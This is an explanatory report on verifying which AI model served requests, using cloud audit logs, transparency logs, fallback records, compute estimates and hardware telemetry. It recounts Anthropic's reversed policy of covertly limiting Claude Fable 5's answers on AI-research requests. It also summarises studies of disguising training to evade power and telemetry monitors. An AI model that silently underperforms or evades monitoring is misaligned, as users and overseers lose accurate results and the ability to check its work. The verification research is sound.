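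The signatures also give the evaluator evidence that AWS would have difficulty denying without claiming that someone had stolen its key. A signed digest, together with the log file it lists, is AWS's own statement that a request for M arrived from the evaluator's account at 14:32:11. If AWS turned out to have answered requests for M with another model that afternoon, the evaluator could use this record to show that it was among the customers affected.

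But AWS can sign more than one version of the same hour's digest. In the example, the altered digest's string has the hash 5. AWS knows the secret number, so it could compute the signature 5⁷ mod 33 = 14 and re-sign the later digests to match. This second history would pass every check. The evaluator could expose it by producing its original copies, but a reader who had seen only one version couldn't tell that another existed. I know of no evidence that AWS has done this, but the signatures don't rule it out.

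### What a public log would add

Append-only public logs address this weakness. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea, describing a service that adds signed statements to a log and returns a receipt for each.

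Such logs usually rely on a tree of hashes. In a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. Repeating the pairing gives two hashes, then one. That last hash, the root, depends on every entry. To prove that one entry is in the log, the operator needs to supply only three other hashes, which the reader can combine with the entry's own hash to recompute the root. For about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. A similar short proof can show that a newer tree contains all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

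Outside witnesses check these proofs as the log grows. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a new state of the log only after verifying that it is consistent with the states it signed before. One honest witness that follows the log is enough to establish that entries were only added to the history it has checked, not changed or removed.

It takes several witnesses to catch an operator that shows different histories to different people. One witness's signature means only that this witness has not been shown a conflicting version, according to a 2022 message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds such logs. If readers require signatures from 8 of 15 witnesses, two conflicting versions would need 16 signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers require 11 of 15, at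 least seven witnesses would have to sign both.

This assumes that the same people don't control all the witnesses. According to a transparency.dev post, one such network had 15 working devices held by custodians, but a single team, TrustFabric, was responsible for all of them. The post calls for more independent operators.

AWS's documentation describes delivering digests to the customer's storage, not to a public log. If AWS published digests in such a log, it could submit only a hash of each one to keep its customers' activity private. The evaluator could then show that its digest had existed since 30 May, and AWS could not replace the digest without the witnesses noticing.

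A public log could still contain false entries. Birkholz and colleagues say that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it, and that issuers can choose to register some statements and withhold others. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, proposes using the same architecture to record when an AI system refuses a request. This could stop a provider from secretly changing its record of past refusals, but it would not by itself show which model had refused.

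A public log can expose a false claim only if somebody can recognise that the claim is false. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a guide that accompanies open-source software for building these logs, makes this a requirement. Certificates meet it because the company that issues a certificate claims to have the domain owner's authorisation, and the domain owner knows whether they gave it. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) therefore promises detection rather than prevention. A false certificate can still appear, but the domain owner can find it in the log.

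Nobody outside the provider can check the claim "M answered this request" the way a domain owner can check a certificate issued for its domain. The evaluator knows what it requested and what it received, and the witnesses know that the log entry has not changed, but none of them saw which weights produced the response.

A log entry could contain a claim that outsiders can test. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* describes a log for the firmware of the USB Armory, a small computer. Each entry identifies the source code, the build tools, and the hash of the finished firmware, so anyone can rebuild the firmware and compare hashes. Outsiders can't run this kind of check on a model whose weights are secret. Even with public weights, a matching hash would only identify the file that the provider named, and the reader would still need evidence that the machine had used that file to answer.

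## Can a model other than the one named in the log answer?

Yes, and providers document several ways this happens. Customers request some switches to another model, to save money or avoid refusals, while others result from safety rules or mistakes. CloudTrail leaves the response field of a model call null, so a customer usually has to check the response itself to see whether another model answered.

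### Aliases and dated versions

The provider maps each model identifier to a set of weights. Some identifiers contain a date, such as "anthropic.claude-3-haiku-20240307-v1:0" on Bedrock, and normally refer to one fixed version. Others are aliases, short names that the provider can point at a newer version later. Suppose an evaluator tests "model-x" in May, and the provider points that name at a new version in July. Someone who repeats the tests under the same name in August will test a different model, but the log entries for the two sets of tests will look alike.

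CloudTrail records the string that the caller sent, so if the caller used an alias, the entry would contain the alias and not the version behind it. The form of the string doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. Our evaluator's "anthropic.claude-opus-4-7" has no date, and a reader would need the provider's documentation from the time of the call to know whether the name could refer to more than one version.

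According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its restricted models for security work, the model an alias resolves to can change and depends on the access OpenAI has approved for the customer. Two customers could therefore send the same alias on the same day and reach different models.

### Inference profiles

An inference profile lets AWS choose the Region, but it shouldn't change the model. In *Implementing Cross-Region Inference with Amazon Bedrock while Maintaining Your Landing Zone Structure*, AWS employees Nocaj and Rollwagen requested "eu.amazon.nova-pro-v1:0", a profile for Amazon's Nova Pro model whose "eu" prefix stands for a fixed set of European Regions. AWS denied the request because their account allowed only Virginia and Frankfurt. The error message listed Nova Pro in eu-west-3, the Paris Region, which means Bedrock had already translated the profile into a specific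 model and Region.

The call succeeded once they relaxed the rule. Its CloudTrail entry, dated 3 March 2025, has the profile's name as the modelId, exactly as the caller wrote it. The entry also contains an inferenceRegion field if inference runs outside the Region that received the call, so if the field is missing, inference ran in the Region that received it.

A reader can therefore usually work out both the model and the Region, but has to trust AWS that Paris and Frankfurt hold the same weights and run them at the same precision. Some profiles cover far more Regions, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes one that can send a request to any supported commercial Region.

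Customers can also create their own profiles to track costs. In the comments under Nocaj and Rollwagen's article, an AWS expert gives an example whose address ends in "application-inference-profile/vgixe80c1w1v". If CloudTrail logs this profile as it logs others, the entry contains no recognisable model name, and a reader would have to find out how the customer set up the profile to identify the model.

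### Prompt routers

A prompt router changes which model answers. The customer chooses a router that covers two models from the same family, usually a large one and a small one. AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* explains that Bedrock predicts how good each model's answer to a prompt would be, then forwards the prompt to the model with the best combination of quality and cost.

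AWS's *Reduce costs and latency with Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing* (2024) gives an example of routing between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Sonnet received a riddle about how many sisters Alice's brothers have, and Haiku received a request to describe a "hello world" program in one line.

To use a router, the caller puts the router's address where the model identifier would go. In AWS's example, the address ends in "default-prompt-router/anthropic.claude:1". The response includes a trace whose invokedModelId field identifies the model Bedrock chose. AWS doesn't publish a sample CloudTrail entry for a routed call, but the entry's modelId presumably contains the router's address, just as it contains the profile's address when the caller uses a profile. If so, the riddle and the "hello world" request would have indistinguishable request parameters in the log.

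The value in invokedModelId may itself need a further lookup. In AWS's example it is an inference profile, so Bedrock still had to choose the Region. AWS's *PromptRouterTrace* also marks the field as not required, so an evaluator should check that their saved responses contain it.

Streamed calls on bedrock-runtime may be an exception, with CloudTrail recording the final model even when a router chose it. According to AWS, the list of resources in a stream-completion event identifies the model that Bedrock invoked, but AWS's only example of such an event involves no router. A customer could easily check this by streaming the riddle and the "hello world" request through a router and comparing the log with the two traces.

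The bill is a weaker check. AWS charges for the model the router selects, so the month's charges should reflect the mix of large and small models, but they won't show which model gave which answer.

### OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex

Customers who use a prompt router have asked for their prompts to be routed, but in February 2026 OpenAI switched models for customers who had asked only for GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model. OpenAI had treated that model's launch as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out.

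OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes safeguards in which automated monitors looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with less cyber capability. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that the monitors might sometimes flag legitimate work.

OpenAI planned to move "from account-level safety checks to request-level checks in most cases", so many of the checks still applied to whole accounts. If a few security tests had caused OpenAI to flag an evaluator's account, later tests on unrelated subjects could also have gone to GPT-5.2. The evaluator's own record of its requests would still have listed GPT-5.3-Codex on every line.

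When OpenAI published its explanation of the rerouting, only the latest alpha version of its command-line program notified users when they had been rerouted. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other programs within days. Until then, users of those programs could get answers from GPT-5.2 without an on-screen notice. OpenAI also said that API request logs would show the responding model.

In *Ask HN*, a Hacker News thread about suspected silent routing, a user posted the record of a response from 12 February whose "model" field contained "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". This is only one person's log, but it fits what OpenAI said about where to look.

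OpenAI's rules for the API differ from those for Codex. When OpenAI detects suspicious activity in the API, it may temporarily revoke access to the model and return an error with the code "cyber_policy". For streamed requests, the error can arrive partway through an answer. An error is much better for an evaluator than an answer from a substitute model, because nobody will mistake the error for the requested model's answer.

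### Claude Fable 5's two kinds of safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, which are automated checks on each request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists the three areas the classifiers blocked at launch: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. When a classifier blocked a request, the API returned a refusal. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer only if the customer had set up a fallback. Customers had to do this in every request because no setting covered a whole account.

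Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives an example in which a customer requests "claude-fable-5", Fable declines, and "claude-opus-4-8" answers instead. The response's top-level "model" field identifies the model that produced the returned message, so in this case it contains "claude-opus-4-8". The "usage.iterations" list has an entry for each attempt, and a marker in the response shows where one model handed over to the other.

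A customer who saves only part of the response can still get this wrong, for two reasons:

- If a classifier stops Fable in the middle of a streamed answer, Opus continues from the text already written. The first message in the stream has already named Fable, so software that saves the model's name from that message will attribute the whole answer to Fable. In fact, each model wrote part of it.

- After a fallback, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model served the conversation. Later requests that allow fallback can go straight to Opus, and those responses have no handover marker because no model declined. The customer has to check the "model" field and usage.iterations.

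Anthropic has since added a default mode in which it chooses the fallback model based on the type of refusal. It doesn't publish this routing for each model, so the customer can learn which model served a refused request only from the response. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback answers. CloudTrail entries have the same weakness when the provider switches models after receiving the request.

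Fable also launched with a safeguard that did not appear in any response field. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that a paragraph in the 319-page system card described it. When Anthropic detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development, it limited how effective Fable's answer was without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

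Under the original safeguard, Fable still answered the request instead of Opus, but the customer did not get Fable's best answer. The "model" field could therefore have correctly contained "claude-fable-5". Fortune (2026) wrote that the program would default to a less capable model, but that fits the later safeguard better than the original one. The low overall share also offers little reassurance to an evaluator testing a model's ability to do AI research, because the evaluator's tests would consist largely of the requests that Anthropic was trying to detect.

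Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day, after strong criticism from researchers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. It had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release the model sooner, but it now called this the wrong tradeoff.

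From then on, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Later in June, the documentation listed a new refusal category, "frontier_llm", which was not in the launch-day guide.

### Fallback on Bedrock

Bedrock did not offer this automatic fallback. The June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that server-side fallback is not available there. The later version lists it for Anthropic's own API and for a service that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud, but not for Bedrock.

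A Bedrock customer can also switch models from its own side. Anthropic's software library can detect a refusal and resend the request to Opus, so AWS receives two calls. If logging covers both, CloudTrail should record Fable in one entry and Opus in another. The log is then more informative than it would be if the provider switched models internally, but the reader still has to work out that the two entries come from the same request.

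The log entry for a refused call would probably look like an ordinary success, because Anthropic returns a refusal as a successful response and CloudTrail would have no error code to record. Suppose a log contains 1,000 calls to Fable, and 40 of them are followed within seconds by a call to Opus. A reader could reasonably guess that Fable refused 40 requests and the evaluator retried them on Opus. Without the retries, the log would contain the same 1,000 calls to Fable and no sign of the refusals, except perhaps a streamed call with an output count of zero.

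None of this affects our evaluator. It sent its requests on 30 May, before Fable 5 existed, and Anthropic doesn't list Opus 4.7 among the models whose classifiers can decline in this way. "anthropic.claude-opus-4-7" is not a prompt router or a prefixed inference profile either. If another model answered the evaluator's requests, the cause must have been something AWS and Anthropic don't describe in these documents.

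### How an evaluation tool records a fallback

Fallbacks can distort an evaluator's results even when the provider discloses them all. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, tracks them. For each answer, Inspect records the model that produced it. If a fallback served the request, Inspect also records the model originally requested, the fallback model and the number of requests affected. It then totals the fallbacks for each sample (one test item) and shows a label such as "anthropic/claude-fable-5 (fallback → claude-opus-4-8)". It also detects later turns that go straight to Opus without a handover marker.

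Suppose an evaluator gives Fable 100 tasks. Fable declines 10 and solves 72 of the other 90. If Opus takes over the 10 and solves 4, the combined score is 76%. Without fallback, Inspect would by default send the refusals to be scored, typically as zero, which gives 72%. On the tasks that Fable attempted, its score is 80%. All three figures are reasonable to report, but it would be wrong to call 76% "Fable's score" because Opus solved 4 of the tasks.

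Inspect supports these fallbacks only on Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock it ignores the setting and gives a warning, so the same test script could produce 76% through Anthropic and 72% through Bedrock. Inspect can be set to stop with an error when a model refuses, so that evaluators don't mistake a refusal for a failure to solve the task.

UK AISI also states that when a fallback model answers, the API doesn't report why the first model declined. Anthropic's documentation now describes a field that gives this reason, but the June version doesn't, so UK AISI's statement probably reflects the older format. An evaluator that saves the complete response can recover the reason even if its software doesn't yet support the field.

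### Faults that leave the name unchanged

Mistakes are harder to detect because the provider may not know about them. Anthropic's September 2025 fault report describes three that made answers worse while customers kept requesting the same models by the same names.

The first was the misrouting of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong servers, and about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. An evaluator that sent 1,000 Sonnet 4 requests when the problem was at its worst would have expected about 160 to be misrouted on Anthropic's own service, but only about two on Bedrock.

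The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer, so a reply to an English question might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters. The third was the compiler fault that sometimes dropped the most likely token. Anthropic did not say what share of traffic these two faults affected, but reported that neither affected other companies' platforms, which would include Bedrock.

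Saved responses would have helped a little, because an evaluator that found Thai characters in its transcripts would have had good reason to ask what had gone wrong. But a slightly worse answer from a misconfigured server looks much like an ordinary bad answer. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that responses identified the servers that produced them.

### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, but it came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a model Meta had tuned for conversation, rather than the one whose weights it had published. The published version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

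Meta's announcement mentioned that an experimental chat version had earned the score. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. People can disagree about whether Meta intended to deceive, but a reader who saw only "Llama 4 Maverick" near the top of a leaderboard would have got the wrong idea about the model they could download.

A perfect audit log wouldn't have prevented this mistake. LMArena could have accurately recorded every call to the experimental model under its full name. The mistake came later, when people applied the result to another model with nearly the same name. LMArena could correct it because Meta had published the weights of the ordinary version. If Meta had kept both versions private, outsiders would have had no independent copy to test.

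### What a customer could detect by saving responses

A saved response may include the name of the model that, according to the provider, produced it. For each case in this section, the table compares that name with the one in the request.

| Case | Name in the request | Name in the response | Would a saved response reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alias moves to a new version | The alias | Sometimes the full version | If the full version is there |
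| A prompt router picks a model | The router | The chosen model, in the trace | Yes, if the trace is there |
| OpenAI reroutes a Codex request | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Yes |
| Opus answers after Fable declines, on Anthropic's API | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Yes |
| Anthropic secretly limits Fable's answer | Fable 5 | Presumably Fable 5 | No |
| A server fault degrades answers | The requested model | Presumably the requested model | Only if the answers look odd |
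| A provider substitutes a model to deceive | The requested model | Whatever the provider writes | Not if the provider is careful |

Saving responses works well for detecting disclosed routing to another model, and that alone justifies doing it. It works poorly for detecting errors and worst for detecting deception. The evaluator should save the whole response with its request ID, including the final record if the response is streamed.

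Some responses don't include a model name. In Nocaj and Rollwagen's example, the response to a Converse call on Bedrock consists of the answer, the reason the model stopped, the token counts and the time taken. Our evaluator's responses may have included a model name. AWS lists "OpenAI/Python 1.50.0" as the user agent in the sample entry, and the response format in the Hacker News log, which is also OpenAI's, has a "model" field. If the evaluator had kept its responses, it could probably have shown readers what AWS put in that field on 30 May.

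That would be only slightly better evidence for premise 2 than the log entry. The evaluator could have edited its saved responses, which CloudTrail's signatures don't protect, and the "model" field is the provider's own statement. If OpenAI had wanted to hide its rerouting, it could have returned "gpt-5.3-codex" in every response, and the user on Hacker News could have reported only a suspicion that the answers had got worse. This is why the researchers who checked unofficial resellers tested how the models behaved instead of relying on the names returned.

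## What does the log show about work on rented machines?

An evaluator can avoid trusting the provider about the weights by running the model itself. Suppose it rents machines from AWS and loads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) onto them. The evaluator knows which model answered, because it can hash the files before loading them. This doesn't help its readers, because instead of trusting AWS about the weights, they now have to trust the evaluator, whose report they doubted in the first place.

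CloudTrail records most of the setup of a rented machine but very little of what then runs on it, so it doesn't settle which model the evaluator loaded and ran.

### Setting up machines, endpoints and training jobs

Customers start virtual machines on Amazon EC2, AWS's machine rental service, with a call named RunInstances, which CloudTrail logs by default. The entry contains the type and number of machines and the ID of the machine image, which is the disk content they start from. One machine type, p5.48xlarge, has eight NVIDIA H100 chips, so an entry for 64 of these machines shows a request for 512 H100s. The entry for a successful call also contains the IDs AWS assigned to the machines, so it is better evidence that something started than an entry for a model call. But the image ID identifies only what was on the disk at startup, and the customer can log in soon afterward and download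 any model weights.

SageMaker splits the work into more steps, and each leaves its own entry. In AWS's sample for CreateEndpoint, a user named "intern" creates "ExampleEndpoint" from "ExampleEndpointConfig", and the entry doesn't mention a model. To find out what an endpoint named "llama-70b" was running, a reader has to follow a trail of names:

1. The CreateEndpoint entry names a configuration.
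2. The CreateEndpointConfig entry for that configuration names a model.
3. The CreateModel entry for that model names a container image (a package of software) and usually a storage path for the weights.

SageMaker logs all such set-up calls as management events, so the log should contain them all if it goes back far enough. UpdateEndpoint calls are also worth checking, because a customer can use one to put a different model behind the same endpoint name.

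A training job starts with CreateTrainingJob, which is also a management event. The customer's request specifies a container image, the locations of the training data and the output, and the type and number of machines. If a customer instead asks SageMaker to search for good training settings, SageMaker launches a series of training jobs itself, and their log entries have the event type AwsServiceEvent. Counting only AwsApiCall entries could therefore miss most of the training, although it works well for model calls.

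### Why a tag or a path is not a fingerprint

The container image name in AWS's CreateModel sample ends in "kmeans:latest". Here "latest" is a tag, which the image's owner can normally move to a new image at any time. If the evaluator created models on 1 May and 30 May and replaced the image in between, both entries could contain "kmeans:latest" even though the software was different. A customer can avoid this by requesting the image by its SHA-256 hash instead of its tag. The entry then identifies the exact software, though not necessarily the weights, because many containers fetch those from storage when they start.

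A storage path has the same weakness as a tag, because the owner can replace the file at that path. Two other records provide some of the missing evidence if the customer sets them up in advance.

The first is a log of file reads from S3. These reads are data events, so the customer has to turn on logging for them. Each entry shows which file was read, when, and with whose credentials. If the customer also has S3 keep old versions of replaced files, someone checking the log can usually work out which version the machine received.

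The second is a checksum. S3 can store a SHA-256 checksum with a file, and if it matches the hash of the developer's published weights, the file was the published one. When a large file is uploaded in parts, the checksum is a hash of the parts' hashes, so the reader has to split the published file in the same way to get a match.

With both records, an evaluator can show that its machine fetched the right weights shortly before the tests. This is decent evidence and costs little to collect. But a dishonest evaluator's software could fetch the right file, leave it unused and load a smaller model from a website outside AWS. That download would leave no S3 read event.

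### Inside the machine

CloudTrail logs calls that AWS services receive. When the evaluator types "python run_tests.py" on its rented machine, the machine's operating system handles the command, so no AWS service receives a call. If the program saves a transcript to S3, S3 receives a call, which can appear in the log. A month of training could therefore leave one entry for starting the machines, some for reading data and saving results, and one for shutting the machines down, but none for the trillions of calculations in between.

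AWS has other services that record what happens in between. CloudWatch Logs can collect log files from the machines, but the customer's software writes those files, so they are only as reliable as the customer. CloudWatch also tracks how busy the machines are. For a SageMaker endpoint, it records every minute how much of the GPUs (the chips that do most of the calculation) and their memory is in use, and AWS keeps these statistics for 15 months.

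The memory figure allows a crude check. A 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, or about 22% of the memory of eight 80 GB chips. If an endpoint on such a machine never used more than 5% of the memory, the model can't have been running there in that form. High memory use is much weaker evidence of which model ran, because serving software often reserves most of the memory whatever the model's size.

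Customers who run models on SageMaker HyperPod, a service for managing clusters of machines, can also record requests and answers. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports data capture for inference workloads* (2026) describes an optional feature that saves all of them, or a sample, to the customer's storage. An evaluator could use these records to support premise 3, that the reported results came from those answers. The feature records the model's inputs and outputs, not its weights, so the reader still has to trust the evaluator about which weights were used.

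### Settings that AWS hides on purpose

AWS deliberately leaves some details out of the log. In a SageMaker training session, the customer sends training instructions one at a time, with a call named ExecuteTrainingOperation. AWS's sample entry for this call, from 16 July 2026, contains the session's name, the sequence number 1 and an ID for the operation. The field for the operation's settings contains only "HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS", as in the sampling calls mentioned earlier. AWS hides the operation's results too.

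AWS doesn't explain the decision further, but privacy is a good reason for it. Companies often give their audit logs to security staff and outside software vendors, who need to know who did what but don't need to see the training data, which could include medical records or trade secrets. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of privacy as a general norm, with cloud services typically designed so that providers can't keep or inspect a customer's code, data or training settings.

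A reader with 400 of these entries could count the operations, put them in order and perhaps notice a missing number, but couldn't tell whether the customer had trained its model on poetry or on virology papers. The fields that would help an auditor most are often those that customers most want to keep private, so anyone who wants audit logs to reveal more about models has to address that conflict.

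### How much computation the machines could have done

The log is more useful for setting an upper limit on how much work a customer could have done. Suppose a company rents 512 H100 chips for 30 days and says it only served a 70-billion-parameter model to its users, but a regulator suspects that the company trained one.

Heim and colleagues recommend multiplying the chips' peak speed by the time they were available and by an assumed rate of use. An H100's peak is about 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds. If the chips achieved 40% of their peak on average, the total is

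512 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 5.25 × 10²³ operations.

A common rule of thumb is that a model needs 2 operations per parameter to process one token. Training needs about 6, because after the first 2 the machine has to work out how to adjust each weight. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the cost of that second stage at about twice the first, which accounts for the other 4. For a 70-billion-parameter model:

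- Training takes 6 × 70 billion = 420 billion operations per token, so the total is enough for about 1.25 trillion tokens.
- Generating text takes 2 × 70 billion = 140 billion operations per token, so the total is enough for about 3.75 trillion tokens.

Both answers fit the same log entries. So would a month split between the two, or a month in which the machines sat idle. The calculation also depends on several assumptions that the log can't confirm:

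| Assumption | What changes if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The chips averaged 40% of their peak | At 100%, the total would be 1.31 × 10²⁴ |
| The company used 16-bit arithmetic | The chips' peak is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic |
| The machines worked for all 30 days | Each idle day removes 1.75 × 10²² operations |
| The model uses every parameter for every token | If it used only 10 billion of the 70 billion, the total would be enough to train on 8.75 trillion tokens |
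| Generating text uses the chips as efficiently as training | It usually doesn't, so 3.75 trillion tokens is generous |

The figure of 5.25 × 10²³ operations is therefore an estimate. To claim a firm upper limit, the regulator should use the chips' full peak in the fastest number format they support. Even a loose limit can rule out very large training runs. A US executive order of 2023, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of peak, this cluster would need almost 16 years to perform that many.

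The limit covers only the machines in the log, and a company could have rented others from Google. The times in the log may also be incomplete, since a customer can shut a machine down from the inside without making a call to AWS. Billing records are a good cross-check because, according to Heim and colleagues, it is highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter the hours and hardware that determine their bills.

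*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows why an electricity meter, though a more direct way to measure the work, is unreliable against someone who is trying to cheat. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values being multiplied. A cheat can run the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for hidden work, so the meter shows a plausible total.

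They tested this on NVIDIA A100 chips and measured hidden work as a share of what the machine could do at full speed on its declared task. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out a share of 1.16. The share can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. An actual schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work hid a share of at least 0.41. Nobody has measured this share on the 512 H100s, but if it were also 0.41, the hidden work would be about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than the whole estimate for the month. The worst case fell to 0.059 when the inspector had much more information and could rerun the declared work under observed conditions.

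### What a provider can tell about the kind of work

The regulator mainly wants to know whether the company was training a model. AWS may be able to tell, because a cloud provider has data about its machines that does not appear in the customer's audit log.

Heim and colleagues reviewed what providers collect, partly by interviewing six of them. Providers already monitored power use and network traffic across their clusters, and some also recorded how busy each chip was. The paper concluded that providers could probably recognise large-scale training and inference from such data. Its main evidence was a classifier, trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs, that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The paper cautioned that researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate could be too high if every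 mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

Verifying which model a customer had deployed was harder. Heim and colleagues judged that providers mostly couldn't do it without looking at the customer's code or data.

Researchers disagree about which signals would help identify large training runs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest using the number of chips, their steady high use and the pattern of messages between them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that traffic between chips within a server would help much, because training and inference both benefit from spreading a model over several chips. They also consider the number of chips a weak signal if a country can split a large job into many small ones. This last objection is weaker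 for an ordinary cloud customer, whose rented machines all appear on its bill.

By 2026, Rahman and Tajdari had run experiments in which they read nine built-in measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, from NVIDIA chips once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including many in which they tried to disguise training as something else. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but it caught 43–87% of the hardest disguises when it hadn't seen that type before. They had designed those disguises with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

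Despite its 98.2% accuracy, the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the periods without training. A chip that serves a model all day has 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so this rate would mean about 88 false flags per chip per day. The errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and a sensible provider would wait for several flags in a row, but 98.2% accuracy doesn't mean near certainty about any one customer. The classifier is also useless if the customer's software can change the readings before the provider sees them.

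Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid that problem by clamping a sensor to the chip's power cable. They made 930 five-second recordings of one H200 chip, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Training stood out mainly because updating the weights limits the chip to the speed of its memory and changes its power draw. They tried four ways of disguising training, which cut its speed by 28–69%. The most successful trained only a small set of added weights and mixed the updates with ordinary inference. A classifier trained on the other three disguises detected it 48–88% of the time, and adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

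*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to check whether a chip is doing the work its customer declared. Kimpson recorded the chip's current during the declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test covered only one chip and a very small model, with 168 million parameters. The method also depends heavily on clean recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm's threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the best-hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

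One power meter for a whole building would take less equipment than a sensor on every chip, if it could detect training. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The readings were simulated, though, and some regular inference jobs might have a similar rhythm.

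The best disguise in that study varied the amount of work in each cycle. It hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the method still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In a small test on real training, the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. With that much extra computation, the company with 512 chips would get about 650 billion tokens' worth of training from its month instead of 1.25 trillion. That loss might deter many companies, although a determined one could accept it.

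These results support some optimism about telling training from inference, at least for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this may become harder as the two grow more alike. Training by reinforcement learning, for example, already involves generating many answers.

They are much less help to the evaluator, who has to show that its machines ran one particular model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that devices on a cluster's network cables might be able to check that most of its memory holds certain weights. This would be very useful evidence, but the method is only a sketch and would need special equipment at the data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a network's design, and even weights, from physical signals, so it may be possible to identify a model this way. None of the 2026 experiments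 tried to. Distinguishing a model from a copy with some further training would be especially hard, because both perform the same sequence of operations on slightly different numbers. A power meter would probably give similar readings for both, even if they answered the evaluator's questions quite differently.

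## Can the model be identified from its answers?

An auditor can often identify the model if they have many of its answers and a trusted copy of the model to compare them with. The auditor puts the same questions to the service and to the copy, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Researchers call this black-box testing because the auditor sees only the text the service returns.

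One answer is rarely enough to identify a model. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time, and two models can give the same answer. The useful evidence is the distribution, meaning how often each possible answer comes up. Suppose M picks 7 half the time when asked for a random digit, and a cheaper model picks 7 30% of the time. A single 7 is weak evidence for M. But if a service gives 1,000 answers and only 310 of them are 7, M almost certainly didn't produce them all.

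### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a formal test for language models. They compared several ways to measure how similar two answers are. The one that worked best with small samples was very simple: line up the two answers and count the positions where they have the same token. The test then computes

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

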